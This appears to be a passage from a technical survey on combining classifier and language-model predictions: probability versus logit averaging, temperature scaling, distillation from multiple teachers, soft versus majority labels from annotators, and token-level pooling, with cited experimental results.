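Averaging networks that are already underconfident makes their calibration worse. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 images with *mixup*, a technique that blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to lower confidence. A single network had an expected calibration error of 7.0%, and the average of 30 had 13.9%, although accuracy rose from 66% to 71%. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) warns that combining calibrated classifiers with a learned rule doesn't generally preserve calibration either.

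### Averaging probabilities or averaging logits

Averaging the networks' logits gives the equally weighted logarithmic pool of their distributions. This pool is usually more confident than the average of their probabilities, because a network with large logits dominates the result. Suppose one network assigns three classes the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and another assigns them (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). Averaging the probabilities gives (0.69, 0.18, 0.13), while averaging the logits gives (0.85, 0.08, 0.07).

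Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, compared averaging logits with averaging probabilities in ensembles of five networks. They used strong regularisation to make the networks underconfident and weak regularisation to make them overconfident. These are the results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs.

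| Members | What is averaged | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | Probabilities | 89.5% | 84.3% | 5.2% | 0.347 |
| Underconfident | Logits | 89.6% | 88.0% | 2.5% | 0.328 |
| Overconfident | Probabilities | 88.7% | 89.4% | 3.0% | 0.407 |
| Overconfident | Logits | 88.9% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 0.542 |

Averaging probabilities and averaging logits give nearly the same accuracy, so the better choice is the one whose confidence bias offsets the members' own. But good calibration on ordinary test images is weak evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues also covered clothing images in heavy noise, so that any confident answer would be a mistake. One of their models combined five networks and ran each 100 times with random units switched off. Its mean confidence on the noisy images was 51% when they averaged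 probabilities and 95% when they averaged logits. With logit averaging, confidence was worse than chance at distinguishing the noisy images from correctly classified ones. They recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical uses, and the same reasoning applies to a student that should abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that for any power mean with r between 0 (the logarithmic pool) and 1 (the linear pool), the pool's log loss on each input is no higher than the members' average. More extreme rules lack this guarantee. When r is at least 0, the power mean of the members' probabilities for the true answer is no smaller than their geometric mean. When r is at most 1, the power means over all outcomes sum to one or less, so rescaling them to sum to one cannot lower them.

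Outside that range the guarantee fails. If two networks give the true answer to a yes/no question probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean of the two is 0.095, but the rescaled pointwise minimum is 0.091. The pointwise maximum fails when networks agree on the true answer. If two networks both give it 0.9 but split the rest between two wrong answers as (0.03, 0.07) and (0.07, 0.03), the rescaled maximum gives it only 0.865.

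In experiments with ensembles of ten, the best r was about 1.4 on CIFAR-100, 0.3 to 0.5 on photographs of skin lesions, and 0.6 to 1 on film reviews, so neither average was best on every dataset. The minimum had a higher log loss than a single network. It did best when Chan and colleagues used it to generate text, but they measured the accuracy of the answers, which doesn't penalise badly scaled probabilities.

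Two thirds of the skin images belong to one class, and such imbalance may favour logit averaging. *The Effects of Ensembling on Long-Tailed Data* (Buchanan, Pleiss and Cunningham, 2023) compared the accuracy of the two averages and also found that the result depends on the dataset. Logit averaging was more accurate when some classes were rare.

Logit averaging also does well when the members see different evidence. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combines networks that each use only sound or only video on CREMA-D, a dataset of clips of actors expressing emotions. Averaging logits was the most accurate method at every ensemble size from two to eight. Averaging calibrated probabilities came second and averaging raw probabilities last. The theory of independent evidence predicts this, since averaging logits gives the same top answer as multiplying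 the members' probabilities.

Training through a logit average can leave the individual predictions poorly calibrated. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) studies networks that decode speech from brain recordings, trained so that the averaged logits from a group of recordings give the right label. On single recordings, these networks were much worse calibrated than ordinarily trained networks because their logits were far too large, though their accuracy on two of the tasks was as good or better. A developer who uses one teacher from such a group on its own can trust its ranking of answers more than its probabilities.

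### Temperature before and after pooling

The last two rows of Rahaman and Thiery's table use the same networks and the same kind of correction, but the ECE is 13.2% when a temperature is fitted to each network before averaging and 3.4% when it is fitted to the pool. Fitting a temperature to a single overconfident network lowers its confidence, and averaging then lowers it again. A temperature fitted to the pool can undo the effect of averaging. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the pool was below 1, so the pool needed sharpening.

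They also tried applying one shared temperature to every network before averaging, but choosing the value that minimises the loss of the average. This worked about as well as pooling first, and it left the individual networks slightly overconfident. Fitting the temperature to the pooled prediction therefore matters more than whether the scaling comes before or after averaging.

Wu and Gales likewise found small differences between calibrating before and after pooling when they chose temperatures to minimise ECE. For ensembles of a strong network on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 3.2% to 1.9% with a separate temperature for each member and to 1.8% with one temperature after averaging. For a much weaker network, it fell from 11.6% to 3.2% and 2.2% respectively. But minimising ECE can make the probabilities worse in other ways. For one of their ensembles, calibrating after pooling reduced the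 ECE from 2.5% to 1.8% but raised the log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. Rahaman and Thiery minimised log loss instead, which avoids raising it on the data used for fitting.

More recent results support fitting to the pool but show smaller gains. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, tested ensembles of four or eight networks on photographs, chemical compounds, forest-cover records and news articles. On the photographs, calibrating each network separately improved the individual networks but made the ensemble's ECE worse. A shared temperature fitted to the ensemble improved its ECE on three of the four tasks, often only modestly, and could make it worse on the chemical compounds. The amount of data held out for fitting mattered more, and 1% to 5% usually worked best. Holding out too little made the temperature unstable, and holding out too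 much weakened the networks.

Fredsgaard and Schmidt got a clearer benefit from deciding jointly when to stop training. They trained all the networks until the ensemble's log loss stopped improving, which was later than each network would have stopped on its own. The ensembles became more accurate, while the individual networks generally became worse calibrated. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further improvement. For a developer who only wants the pool as a target, slightly overtrained teachers can be better than well-calibrated ones.

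It still makes sense to calibrate the members first when some are more overconfident than others, because otherwise the most overconfident one has too much influence. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) pairs a standard classifier with one built to be robust to changes in the data. On familiar data, all the ways of combining them were about equally accurate, but overall, calibrating each model before averaging was a better use of the validation data than tuning the weights of the average. A developer can also do both corrections by calibrating unlike teachers, pooling them, and then fitting a second temperature to the pool.

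With a logarithmic pool, a shared temperature gives the same result before or after pooling, because both operations raise probabilities to powers. With a linear pool, the order can change which answer is more likely. The three teachers in the earlier example give "yes" probabilities of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.20, which average 0.48. No temperature applied after averaging can raise that above one half. Applying a temperature of 2 to each teacher first changes the probabilities to 0.91, 0.37 and 0.33, which average 0.54.

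### Distillation has a temperature of its own

Wang and Yoon describe the standard procedure, which divides the logits of both teacher and student by the same temperature ρ during training. This softens the target, so small probabilities count for more. The developer then uses the student at a temperature of 1. With one teacher, the temperature cancels out if the student matches its target exactly.

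With several teachers it doesn't cancel. Let sₖ be teacher k's distribution softened at temperature ρ. A student that exactly matches the average of the softened distributions will, at a temperature of 1, have the distribution

t(x) = [Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x)]^ρ / Z.

For the two teachers of the running example, (0.80, 0.01, 0.19) and (0.01, 0.80, 0.19), this gives the following students.

| Training temperature ρ | Student at a temperature of 1 |
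|---|---|
| 1 (linear pool) | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) |
| 2 | (0.36, 0.36, 0.28) |
| 4 | (0.31, 0.31, 0.37) |
| 10 | (0.27, 0.27, 0.46) |
| Limit as ρ grows (logarithmic pool) | (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) |

At a high temperature, the softened probabilities are almost linear in the logits, so averaging them is almost the same as averaging logits. A developer who averages probabilities and trains with forward KL can therefore end up close to a logarithmic pool just by raising the distillation temperature. In this example, the student's most probable response changes to "I don't know" between temperatures of 2 and 4.

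The choice between one pooled target and several separate ones matters less than it may seem, because by the forward-KL identity, a single-output student that imitates every teacher separately is imitating their average, provided all the terms use the same temperature. Zuchniak (2022), in *Multi-teacher knowledge distillation as an effective method for compressing ensembles*, trained students to imitate either the geometric centre of the teachers' predictions or every teacher independently, using two network architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The distilled students outperformed networks of the same size trained in the standard way, but Zuchniak measured classification accuracy, which can't show whether the students inherited the ensemble's confidence.

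### Students often miss their target

These calculations assume that the student matches its target, but in practice it often doesn't. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021) measured *fidelity*, or how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's on new inputs. Large gaps remained even when the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have copied it perfectly. The paper traced much of the problem to optimisation. A student that started near the teacher's weights could recover the teacher, while one that started from random weights settled on a different solution.

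In one experiment, three networks were distilled into one on CIFAR-100. Adding synthetic images to the distillation data raised the student's fidelity to the ensemble and slightly raised its accuracy. With a single teacher of the student's own size, adding images also raised fidelity but lowered accuracy. Closer imitation is therefore more useful when the teacher is an ensemble, because the ensemble performs better than the student would if trained alone.

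*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan et al., 2023) found on image and language data that students tend to exaggerate their teacher's confidence. A student of an underconfident pool may therefore be better calibrated than the pool, while a student of an overconfident pool is likely to be worse. Nothing makes the pool's underconfidence and the student's exaggeration equal in size, so it would be unwise to rely on them cancelling.

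The choice of training inputs adds to the problem. Developers often distil on the teachers' own training examples, where the teachers are most certain and agree most. Rahaman and Thiery found that their ensembles became less certain as test images got further from the training set. A student trained only on the teachers' training images therefore sees few examples of the uncertainty it should reproduce elsewhere. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) addresses this by altering the inputs to bring out differences between the teachers. It also scores calibration with and without temperature scaling. If one temperature removes most of the error, the student's confidence was on the wrong scale, and any error that remains means that the student is confident about the wrong inputs.

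A developer should therefore measure the student's own calibration and fit a final temperature to the student. This requires held-out data, because Rahaman and Thiery found that temperatures fitted on the training set did not improve calibration.

### What a single target leaves out

Even a student that copies the pool perfectly lacks some of the information in the teachers' distributions. Suppose two teachers give "yes" probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 on a yes/no question, and two others give 0.99 and 0.01. The linear, logarithmic and multiplicative pools all return 0.5 for both pairs. But the first two teachers both have low confidence, perhaps because the question is a toss-up, while the other two are confident in opposite answers, so at least one of them is badly wrong.

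Both linear pools have an entropy of 0.693 nats, but the teachers' disagreement, measured by the constant C from the forward-KL identity, accounts for 0.005 nats of it when the teachers are unsure and 0.637 nats when they are confident. Ordinary distillation gives the student no information about C.

*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2020) trains the student to predict the spread of the teachers as well as their centre. For each input, the student outputs a positive number αₓ for every class x. These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which here describes where the teachers' probability vectors are likely to lie. The student's ordinary prediction for class x is αₓ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. A large α₀ means that the teachers should lie close together. Training maximises the average log density of the teachers' actual distributions:

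ln Γ(α₀) − Σₓ ln Γ(αₓ) + Σₓ (αₓ − 1) × [average over teachers of ln pₖ(x)],

where Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial.

This formula depends on the teachers only through their average log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the geometric means before rescaling. The student therefore gets all the information in the logarithmic pool, plus the rescaling constant Z, which reflects how much the teachers disagree. For the two unsure teachers, the best parameters are about (50, 50), which describe teachers clustered tightly around one half. For the two confident teachers, they are about (0.24, 0.24), which put most of the density near certainty of "yes" and certainty of "no".

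Malinin and colleagues distilled ensembles of 100 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The students came close to the ensembles' accuracy and were better than ordinary distilled students at detecting their own errors and inputs unlike the training data. Confident teachers produce distributions that an untrained student's Dirichlet fits very badly, so training starts with softened teacher distributions and gradually removes the softening.

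The logarithms cause trouble when there are many classes. Lowering a teacher's probability for an irrelevant class from one in a million to one in a hundred million makes no practical difference, but it changes the log probability by 4.6. With thousands of such classes, training goes largely toward matching these tiny probabilities. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) analysed this problem in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* and changed the target. They summarised the ensemble as a single Dirichlet distribution, then trained the student toward it with reverse KL. This made the method work on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, and on English–German translation, with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens.

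*Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (Fathullah, Xia and Gales, 2023) trains the student to predict the spread of the teachers' logits instead of their probabilities. On large translation tasks, the students matched the ensemble's quality and beat the ensemble by up to about 10% at detecting unfamiliar inputs, measured by the area under the ROC curve. *Hydra* (Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler design that gives the student a shared body and a separate output head for each teacher, so that disagreement between the heads represents disagreement between the teachers.

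All these students can reproduce only the disagreement among their teachers. If the teachers learned from the same data and share a blind spot, they will all assign high probability to the same wrong answer, and the students will learn to do the same.

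## Should annotators' disagreement be kept or settled by vote?

A network in an ensemble assigns a probability to every outcome, but an annotator usually gives a single label. Suppose ten people label a photograph, and seven say "cat" and three say "dog". A developer can build any of three targets from these votes. The *majority label* puts all the probability on "cat". The *soft label* is the vote distribution, (0.7, 0.3), which is the linear pool of the ten votes. A *sampled label* is one annotator's answer, drawn at random each time the photograph appears in training, so it is "cat" about 70% of the time.

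When each annotator gives a single label, the practical choice is between averaging and voting, because most other pooling rules fail. Each vote gives zero probability to every label but one, so if two annotators disagree, the product, the geometric mean and the pointwise minimum are zero for every label. The pointwise median gives the same result as a majority vote when one label has more than half the votes.

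Training on sampled labels amounts to averaging in expectation, because the expected gradient is the same as for the soft label, just as when one teacher is drawn at random. Sampling only adds noise. *Same Target, Different Basins* gives the total variance of this noise as 1 − Σ p(x)², where p is the vote distribution. The variance is 0.42 for the photograph and zero when the annotators all agree.

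### What students learn from each target

*Same Target, Different Basins* compares the three targets on CIFAR-10H, a dataset with about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The student classifiers were trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest, with ten random seeds. In the table, the KL divergence is from the annotators' distribution to the student's. The last column is the correlation, across images, between the entropy of the votes and the entropy of the student's prediction. It is high if the student is unsure about the same images as people.

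| Target | Accuracy | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 85.7% | 0.575 | 0.29 |
| Soft label | 86.9% | 0.356 | 0.39 |
| Sampled label | 87.0% | 0.352 | 0.39 |

Soft and sampled labels are indistinguishable here, as their shared expected gradient suggests, and both match the annotators much better than majority labels do.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, found the same pattern on three datasets. They trained a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network, tuning the settings separately for soft and majority labels. Compared with majority labels, soft labels reduced the KL divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They reduced it by 16% on POPQUORN, a set of politeness ratings with about seven annotators per text,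 and by 32% on a subset of CIFAR-10H chosen for its many ambiguous images. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but these three figures average 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two datasets.

Singh and colleagues also argue that the loss must be forward KL. They mistakenly state that for votes of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is lowest when the student puts all its probability on the first answer. Reverse KL is 0.51 nats for that student and zero for one that matches the votes. Majority voting removes the uncertainty from the target itself. If the target keeps it, a student that can output any distribution would learn it under either direction of the loss.

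Some of the accuracy that researchers credit to soft labels may come from relabelling. Replacing a dataset's original labels with new annotators' votes both corrects old mistakes and preserves disagreement. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They recruited 480 people to re-annotate handwritten digits and a second set of ambiguous digits, made by a generative network that blended two digits. About six people saw each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

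On the ambiguous digits, switching from new majority labels to soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy, depending on the network and on whether the annotators agreed about the test image. Relabelling alone added 9.0 to 14.8 points on images that the annotators agreed on, but only 0.7 to 4.4 points on the others. On the ordinary digits, soft labels added 0.9 to 4.9 points and relabelling made little difference.

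The probabilities improved more consistently. For ambiguous digits on which people disagreed, soft labels cut the KL divergence from about 0.91 to between 0.48 and 0.55. The original labels for these digits came from a model's probabilities, and students trained on them were confident about very different images from the ones people found clear. A teacher model's soft labels are therefore a poor substitute for human votes if the aim is to reproduce human uncertainty. Pavlovic and colleagues worked mainly with digits and small networks, and they caution against assuming similar results for complex natural images or language.

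More elaborate ways of using the votes have not done better. Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets in 2025. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) reports that the two most successful were soft labels and treating each annotator's label as a separate training example. By the forward-KL identity, these two methods have the same target if every item has the same number of annotators. The 2026 paper adds that closely matching the annotators' distribution does not guarantee good decisions, which also depend on how serious each mistake is.

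### How many annotators does a soft label need?

With few annotators, the vote shares are a rough estimate. If people in general would split 62/25/13 over an item, three randomly chosen annotators will all give the same label about a quarter of the time, and the item will then look unambiguous.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained language models on labels from random subsets of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators. Training on soft labels from all 100 annotators gave better results than training on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement each subset achieved.

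| Annotators per item | Share of the gain in KL divergence | Share of the gain in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the probability of the most common label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Ranking items by ambiguity also requires good estimates for the rarer labels. About ten annotators are therefore enough if the student's probabilities should be right on average, but 20 to 50 are better if it has to recognise contentious inputs. Safety ratings of chatbot conversations showed a similar pattern, although the exact numbers may not apply to tasks with more labels.

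Adding a small constant to each vote count can make up for some missing annotators. With ten votes split 7/3/0, adding one third to each count gives (0.67, 0.30, 0.03) instead of (0.7, 0.3, 0). In Kohli's experiment, this lowered the KL divergence with ten annotators from 0.150 to 0.137, almost the 0.136 reached with all 100. The entropy correlation improved less.

An even cheaper alternative is *label smoothing*, which needs no extra annotators. It takes a fraction α of the probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

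t(x) = (1 − α) × [1 if x is the majority label, otherwise 0] + α/K.

If this worked as well as real votes, the extra annotations would be a waste of money. Kohli tried five values of α. The table shows the KL divergence for test items in three groups, based on how much people disagreed about them.

| Target | Least disagreement | Middle | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.158 | 0.222 | 0.299 |
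| Smoothed, α = 0.3 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| Smoothed, α = 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.196 | 0.143 |
| Soft label | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.167 |

Heavy smoothing beats soft labels on the most ambiguous items but is much worse on clear ones, because it adds the same uncertainty everywhere. It doesn't help a student learn which items are ambiguous. The entropy correlation was 0.64 for soft labels, 0.49 for majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 for smoothing at every value of α.

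Kohli kept the set of items fixed, so the experiment does not show whether a developer with a limited budget should collect more votes per item or label more items. Kohli also used all 100 annotators' votes to decide when to stop training, which makes small numbers of annotators look slightly better than they would be in practice.

Sampled labels may have an advantage when votes are scarce. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, the log loss against the full vote distribution was 0.586 for soft labels built from five votes per image and 0.560 for labels sampled from the same votes. Using the votes in a fixed order, one per pass through the data, worked about as well as random sampling. Single labels beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons, which covered three ways of presenting the single labels and 5 to 50 votes per image. But this evidence is weak because there were only five seeds and none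 of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, by about as much as they trailed single labels.

The labels need to keep changing. When the full vote distribution was available, the log loss was 0.503 with a new label for every pass through the data, but 0.669 when each label stayed the same for 50 passes. A network can memorise a label that doesn't change and then become confident in one annotator's opinion.

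### Calibration without a single right answer

Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy, and researchers usually count an answer as correct if it matches the majority label. This penalises students that report disagreement correctly. Suppose annotators split 62/25/13 on every item in a group, and a student predicts (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) for each one. The first label always has the majority, so the student's top answer counts as correct on 100% of the items. Its confidence is 62%, so its calibration error is 38 points. A student that gave the first label a probability of 100% would have no calibration error on these items.

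In Kohli's experiment, which students were better calibrated depended on whether calibration was measured against majority labels or vote distributions. Against majority labels, the calibration error was 3.6% for students trained on majority labels and 9.8% for students trained on soft labels. Against the vote distributions, the errors were 9.0% and 3.1%.

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting an answer as correct if it matches a label drawn at random from the annotators' distribution. The student with 62% confidence is then right 62% of the time. The paper also shows that temperature scaling can worsen calibration by this measure if the developer fits it to majority labels. In a small artificial dataset, one of three clusters had a 70/30 label split, and its majority label was always the 70% one. Temperature scaling reduced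 the calibration error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised it against sampled labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident about the ambiguous cluster as well.

To fix this, they fit the same corrections to the votes, which doesn't require retraining the network. The table gives the calibration error against sampled labels for one network on each dataset. The *matrix* method is more flexible than temperature scaling because it can adjust each logit using all the others.

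| Correction | Fitted to | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Temperature | Vote distributions | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| Temperature | One random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
| Temperature | Smoothed majority labels | 1.57% | 4.16% |
| Matrix | Majority labels | 4.46% | 11.55% |
| Matrix | Vote distributions | 1.25% | 2.57% |

With majority labels, the more flexible method did slightly worse than a temperature, so the target matters more here than the method. One random vote per item was enough to fit the temperature because it is a single number fitted to thousands of items, so the randomness in the votes averages out. A network in training has enough parameters to memorise those votes, so it needs more votes per item.

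Smoothing failed to show a student which items are ambiguous, but it works much better for this purpose. Tao and colleagues set the amount of smoothing to the network's average uncertainty about the majority label. This assumes that the network is about as uncertain as people are, which is not always true. For one network on photographs of skin disease, the method reduced the error only from 17.0% to 15.5%, while fitting to vote distributions reduced it to 7.1%. The annotations for these photographs were simulated from typical rates of disagreement between dermatologists.

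### When disagreement is error

All these measures treat the vote distribution as the truth, which makes it the wrong target if each item has one correct label and annotators sometimes get it wrong. Suppose a yes/no question starts at even odds, and each of ten annotators is independently right 80% of the time. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds of yes by 4, and each no vote divides them by 4. If seven say yes and three say no, the odds of yes are 4⁷ to 4³, or 256 to 1, a probability of 0.996. A soft label would give yes only 0.7. Multiplication is correct here because the votes are independent evidence, and averaging them understates how likely the majority answer is.

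The statisticians Dawid and Skene turned this reasoning into a method in 1979. Each item has one true class, and each annotator has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each reported label for each true class. The probability that the true class is k is then

P(k | votes) = P(k) × P₁(vote 1 | k) × … × Pₙ(vote n | k) / Z.

Neither the true classes nor the error rates are known at the start. The method begins with a guess at the classes, such as the vote shares, and estimates each annotator's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to improve the estimate of the classes, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Reliable annotators get more influence, which can overturn a majority. If an annotator who is right 90% of the time says A and two who are right 60% of the time say B, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in favour of A, which gives A a probability of 0.8.

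The method can go badly wrong when the disagreement is genuine. Kohli applied it to two sets of conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. In the set where nearly every annotator had rated every conversation, it was more than 99% sure of the answer for 98% of the conversations. With ten annotators, its KL divergence from the full vote distribution was 4.29, compared with 0.32 for the raw vote shares. This is probably because the method counted every minority opinion as a mistake, which also led it to estimate that annotators in both sets recognised a safe conversation only 50% to 61% of the time, hardly better than chance. Kohli acknowledges that the comparison can't prove the votes are right, because it uses them as the standard. But it does show how much disagreement is lost when the method assumes that each conversation has a single true answer.

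*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) gives a different argument for voting. It analyses yes/no classifiers with a straight boundary between the classes. A student trained on majority labels learns the probability that a majority says yes, which is more extreme than the probability that one annotator does. If 70% of annotators would say yes, a majority of three says yes 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. With many annotators, the student's log-odds are too large by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of annotators.

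Majority labels also waste data if the student's model of the labelling process is correct. With m annotators, the variance of the estimated boundary then falls as 1/m if the student uses every label, but only as 1/√m if it uses majority labels, because after a vote only examples close to the boundary still carry information. If the model is wrong, perhaps because it treats annotators of differing reliability alike, majority labels do better. The variance still falls as 1/√m with majority labels, but with every label it stops falling as annotators are added.

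Voting is thus a reasonable choice for a developer who needs only the top answer and doesn't trust the model of the annotators, provided the questions aren't linked in ways that let majority answers contradict each other. The theory assumes all annotators share the same underlying boundary, so it doesn't cover people with different standards. In Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, on two real datasets and one partly artificial one, students trained on majority labels were less accurate and also poorly calibrated.

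### Telling error from ambiguity

Genuine disagreement seems to be common in the data used to train language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that annotators disagree on more than 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences and ratings for model answers, and that fewer than a quarter of those disagreements are purely due to error. The paper counts a label as an error if the annotator chose it for an invalid reason, such as carelessness, a misunderstanding of the instructions or a technical fault.

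*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends correcting mistakes and clarifying the guidelines when disagreement comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and preserving disagreement when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. A developer who isn't sure which case applies can clarify the guidelines, have a sample relabelled and see whether the disagreement shrinks.

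If annotators made random slips at the same rate on every item, their vote shares would tend towards a smoothed label, and training on smoothed labels would work as well as training on real votes. Kohli's results rule this out for ChaosNLI. Students trained on the votes of 80 annotators also predicted the votes of the other 20 better than students trained on smoothed labels did, so the pattern isn't peculiar to one group of people. But disagreement that varies by item can still be error, since people make more mistakes on difficult questions.

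Where an independent answer exists, a developer can use it to decide whether to keep the disagreement. A biopsy, for example, shows whether a skin lesion is malignant, so the developer can take all the lesions on which doctors split seven to three and count how often the majority was right. If it was right about 70% of the time, the vote share is a calibrated probability. If it was right 99% of the time, the student should put much more than 70% on the majority's answer. Sometimes the developer must first decide what the student should predict, such as what a digit's writer meant or what most readers see. Pavlovic and colleagues note that a writer may mean a 7 where most readers see a 1.

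When there is no independent answer to check labels against, the pattern of disagreement can still help show whether it is random error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides the variation in labels into parts that come from the item, from the annotator and from the way particular annotators agree or disagree with each other. In its case study, much of the variation came from stable differences between annotators and from pairs who consistently agreed or disagreed, neither of which random slips would produce. A stable difference isn't always a legitimate opinion, though, because someone who has misread the instructions will also be consistent.

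Real datasets often contain both errors and genuine disagreement, and a developer can try to remove the errors before averaging. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows one true label per group of annotators, such as an age group, instead of one for everyone. It treats a label as noise if it departs from what the annotator's own group tends to say. In simulations with a majority and a minority group, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method that assumes a single truth. Small groups need many more annotations per item. Five gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the annotators, but a group of 10% would have needed more than 15.

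On real politeness ratings, students trained on these cleaned labels predicted each group's votes better than students trained on majority labels or raw annotations. Majority labels also often beat raw annotations, but Ivey and colleagues' raw-annotation student had a separate output for every annotator, each trained on few examples. Singh and colleagues instead trained a single output on the vote distribution, which may explain their seemingly contradictory result on the same dataset. Ivey and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that modelling every annotator separately can be noisy, but it doesn't show whether cleaned labels beat an ordinary soft label.

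None of the methods differed significantly on ratings of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues read the examples and found most of them highly subjective. Some annotators objected to an encouraging comment because it contained vulgar language, and others excused an unkind one as sarcasm. People within the same group disagreed in this way, so a lack of differences between groups is not evidence that the remaining disagreement is error.

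## What happens when pooling is applied to text one token at a time?

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability it gives a text is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn. A developer whose teachers are language models can therefore pool at two levels. Whole-text pooling applies the pooling rule to the teachers' distributions over all possible texts, while token-level pooling applies it to their next-token distributions at each position. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over, so most methods pool at the token level.

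The two levels can give very different results. Suppose the teachers of the running example write A as "It rained", B as "It snowed" and the third response as "I don't know". Both teachers give the opening word "It" a probability of 0.81 and "I" 0.19. They disagree only about the word after "It", where teacher 1 gives "rained" 0.99 and teacher 2 gives "snowed" 0.99.

| Rule | Pooling whole texts | Pooling each token |
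|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) |
| Logarithmic pool | (0.24, 0.24, 0.52) | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) |
| Multiplicative pool | (0.15, 0.15, 0.69) | (0.47, 0.47, 0.05) |
| Pointwise minimum | (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | (0.405, 0.405, 0.19) |

At the token level, the teachers choose between answering and declining before they reach the word they disagree on, so the logarithmic pool and the minimum leave "I don't know" at 0.19. The first word effectively merges A and B into "some answer", and these rules can give different results when answers are merged before pooling. If the teachers wrote B as "Snow fell" instead, they would disagree at the first word, and the token-level logarithmic pool would give "I don't know" 0.52 again. The target therefore depends on how the teachers phrase their answers.

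### The linear pool needs weights that change

The linear pool comes out the same at both levels here only because both teachers gave "It" the same probability. To find the general rule, let c be the text so far and pₖ(c) the probability that teacher k gives to a text starting with c. The whole-text pool gives this opening the probability Σₖ wₖpₖ(c), and gives c followed by the token x the probability Σₖ wₖpₖ(c)pₖ(x | c). Dividing the second by the first gives the pool's next-token distribution:

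t(x | c) = Σₖ wₖ(c) pₖ(x | c), where wₖ(c) = wₖpₖ(c) / Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ(c).

Di, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* for teachers that write fixed-length texts. Each teacher's original weight is multiplied by the probability that teacher gave the text so far. If two teachers start with equal weights and give the opening probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their weights for the next token should be 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to sum to 1.

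Keeping the weights fixed at every token can produce texts that no teacher would be likely to write. Suppose teacher 1 opens with "San" 90% of the time and teacher 2 does so 10% of the time. After "San", teacher 1 continues with "Francisco" 95% of the time and "Diego" 5% of the time, and teacher 2 does the reverse. Teacher 1 then gives "San Diego" a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and teacher 2 gives it 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the whole-text average is 0.07. Averaging token by token with fixed equal weights gives "San" 0.5 and then "Diego" 0.5, so "San Diego" gets 0.25. That is more than twice what either teacher gives it, because the rule combines teacher 1's high probability of "San" with teacher 2's high probability of "Diego" after "San".

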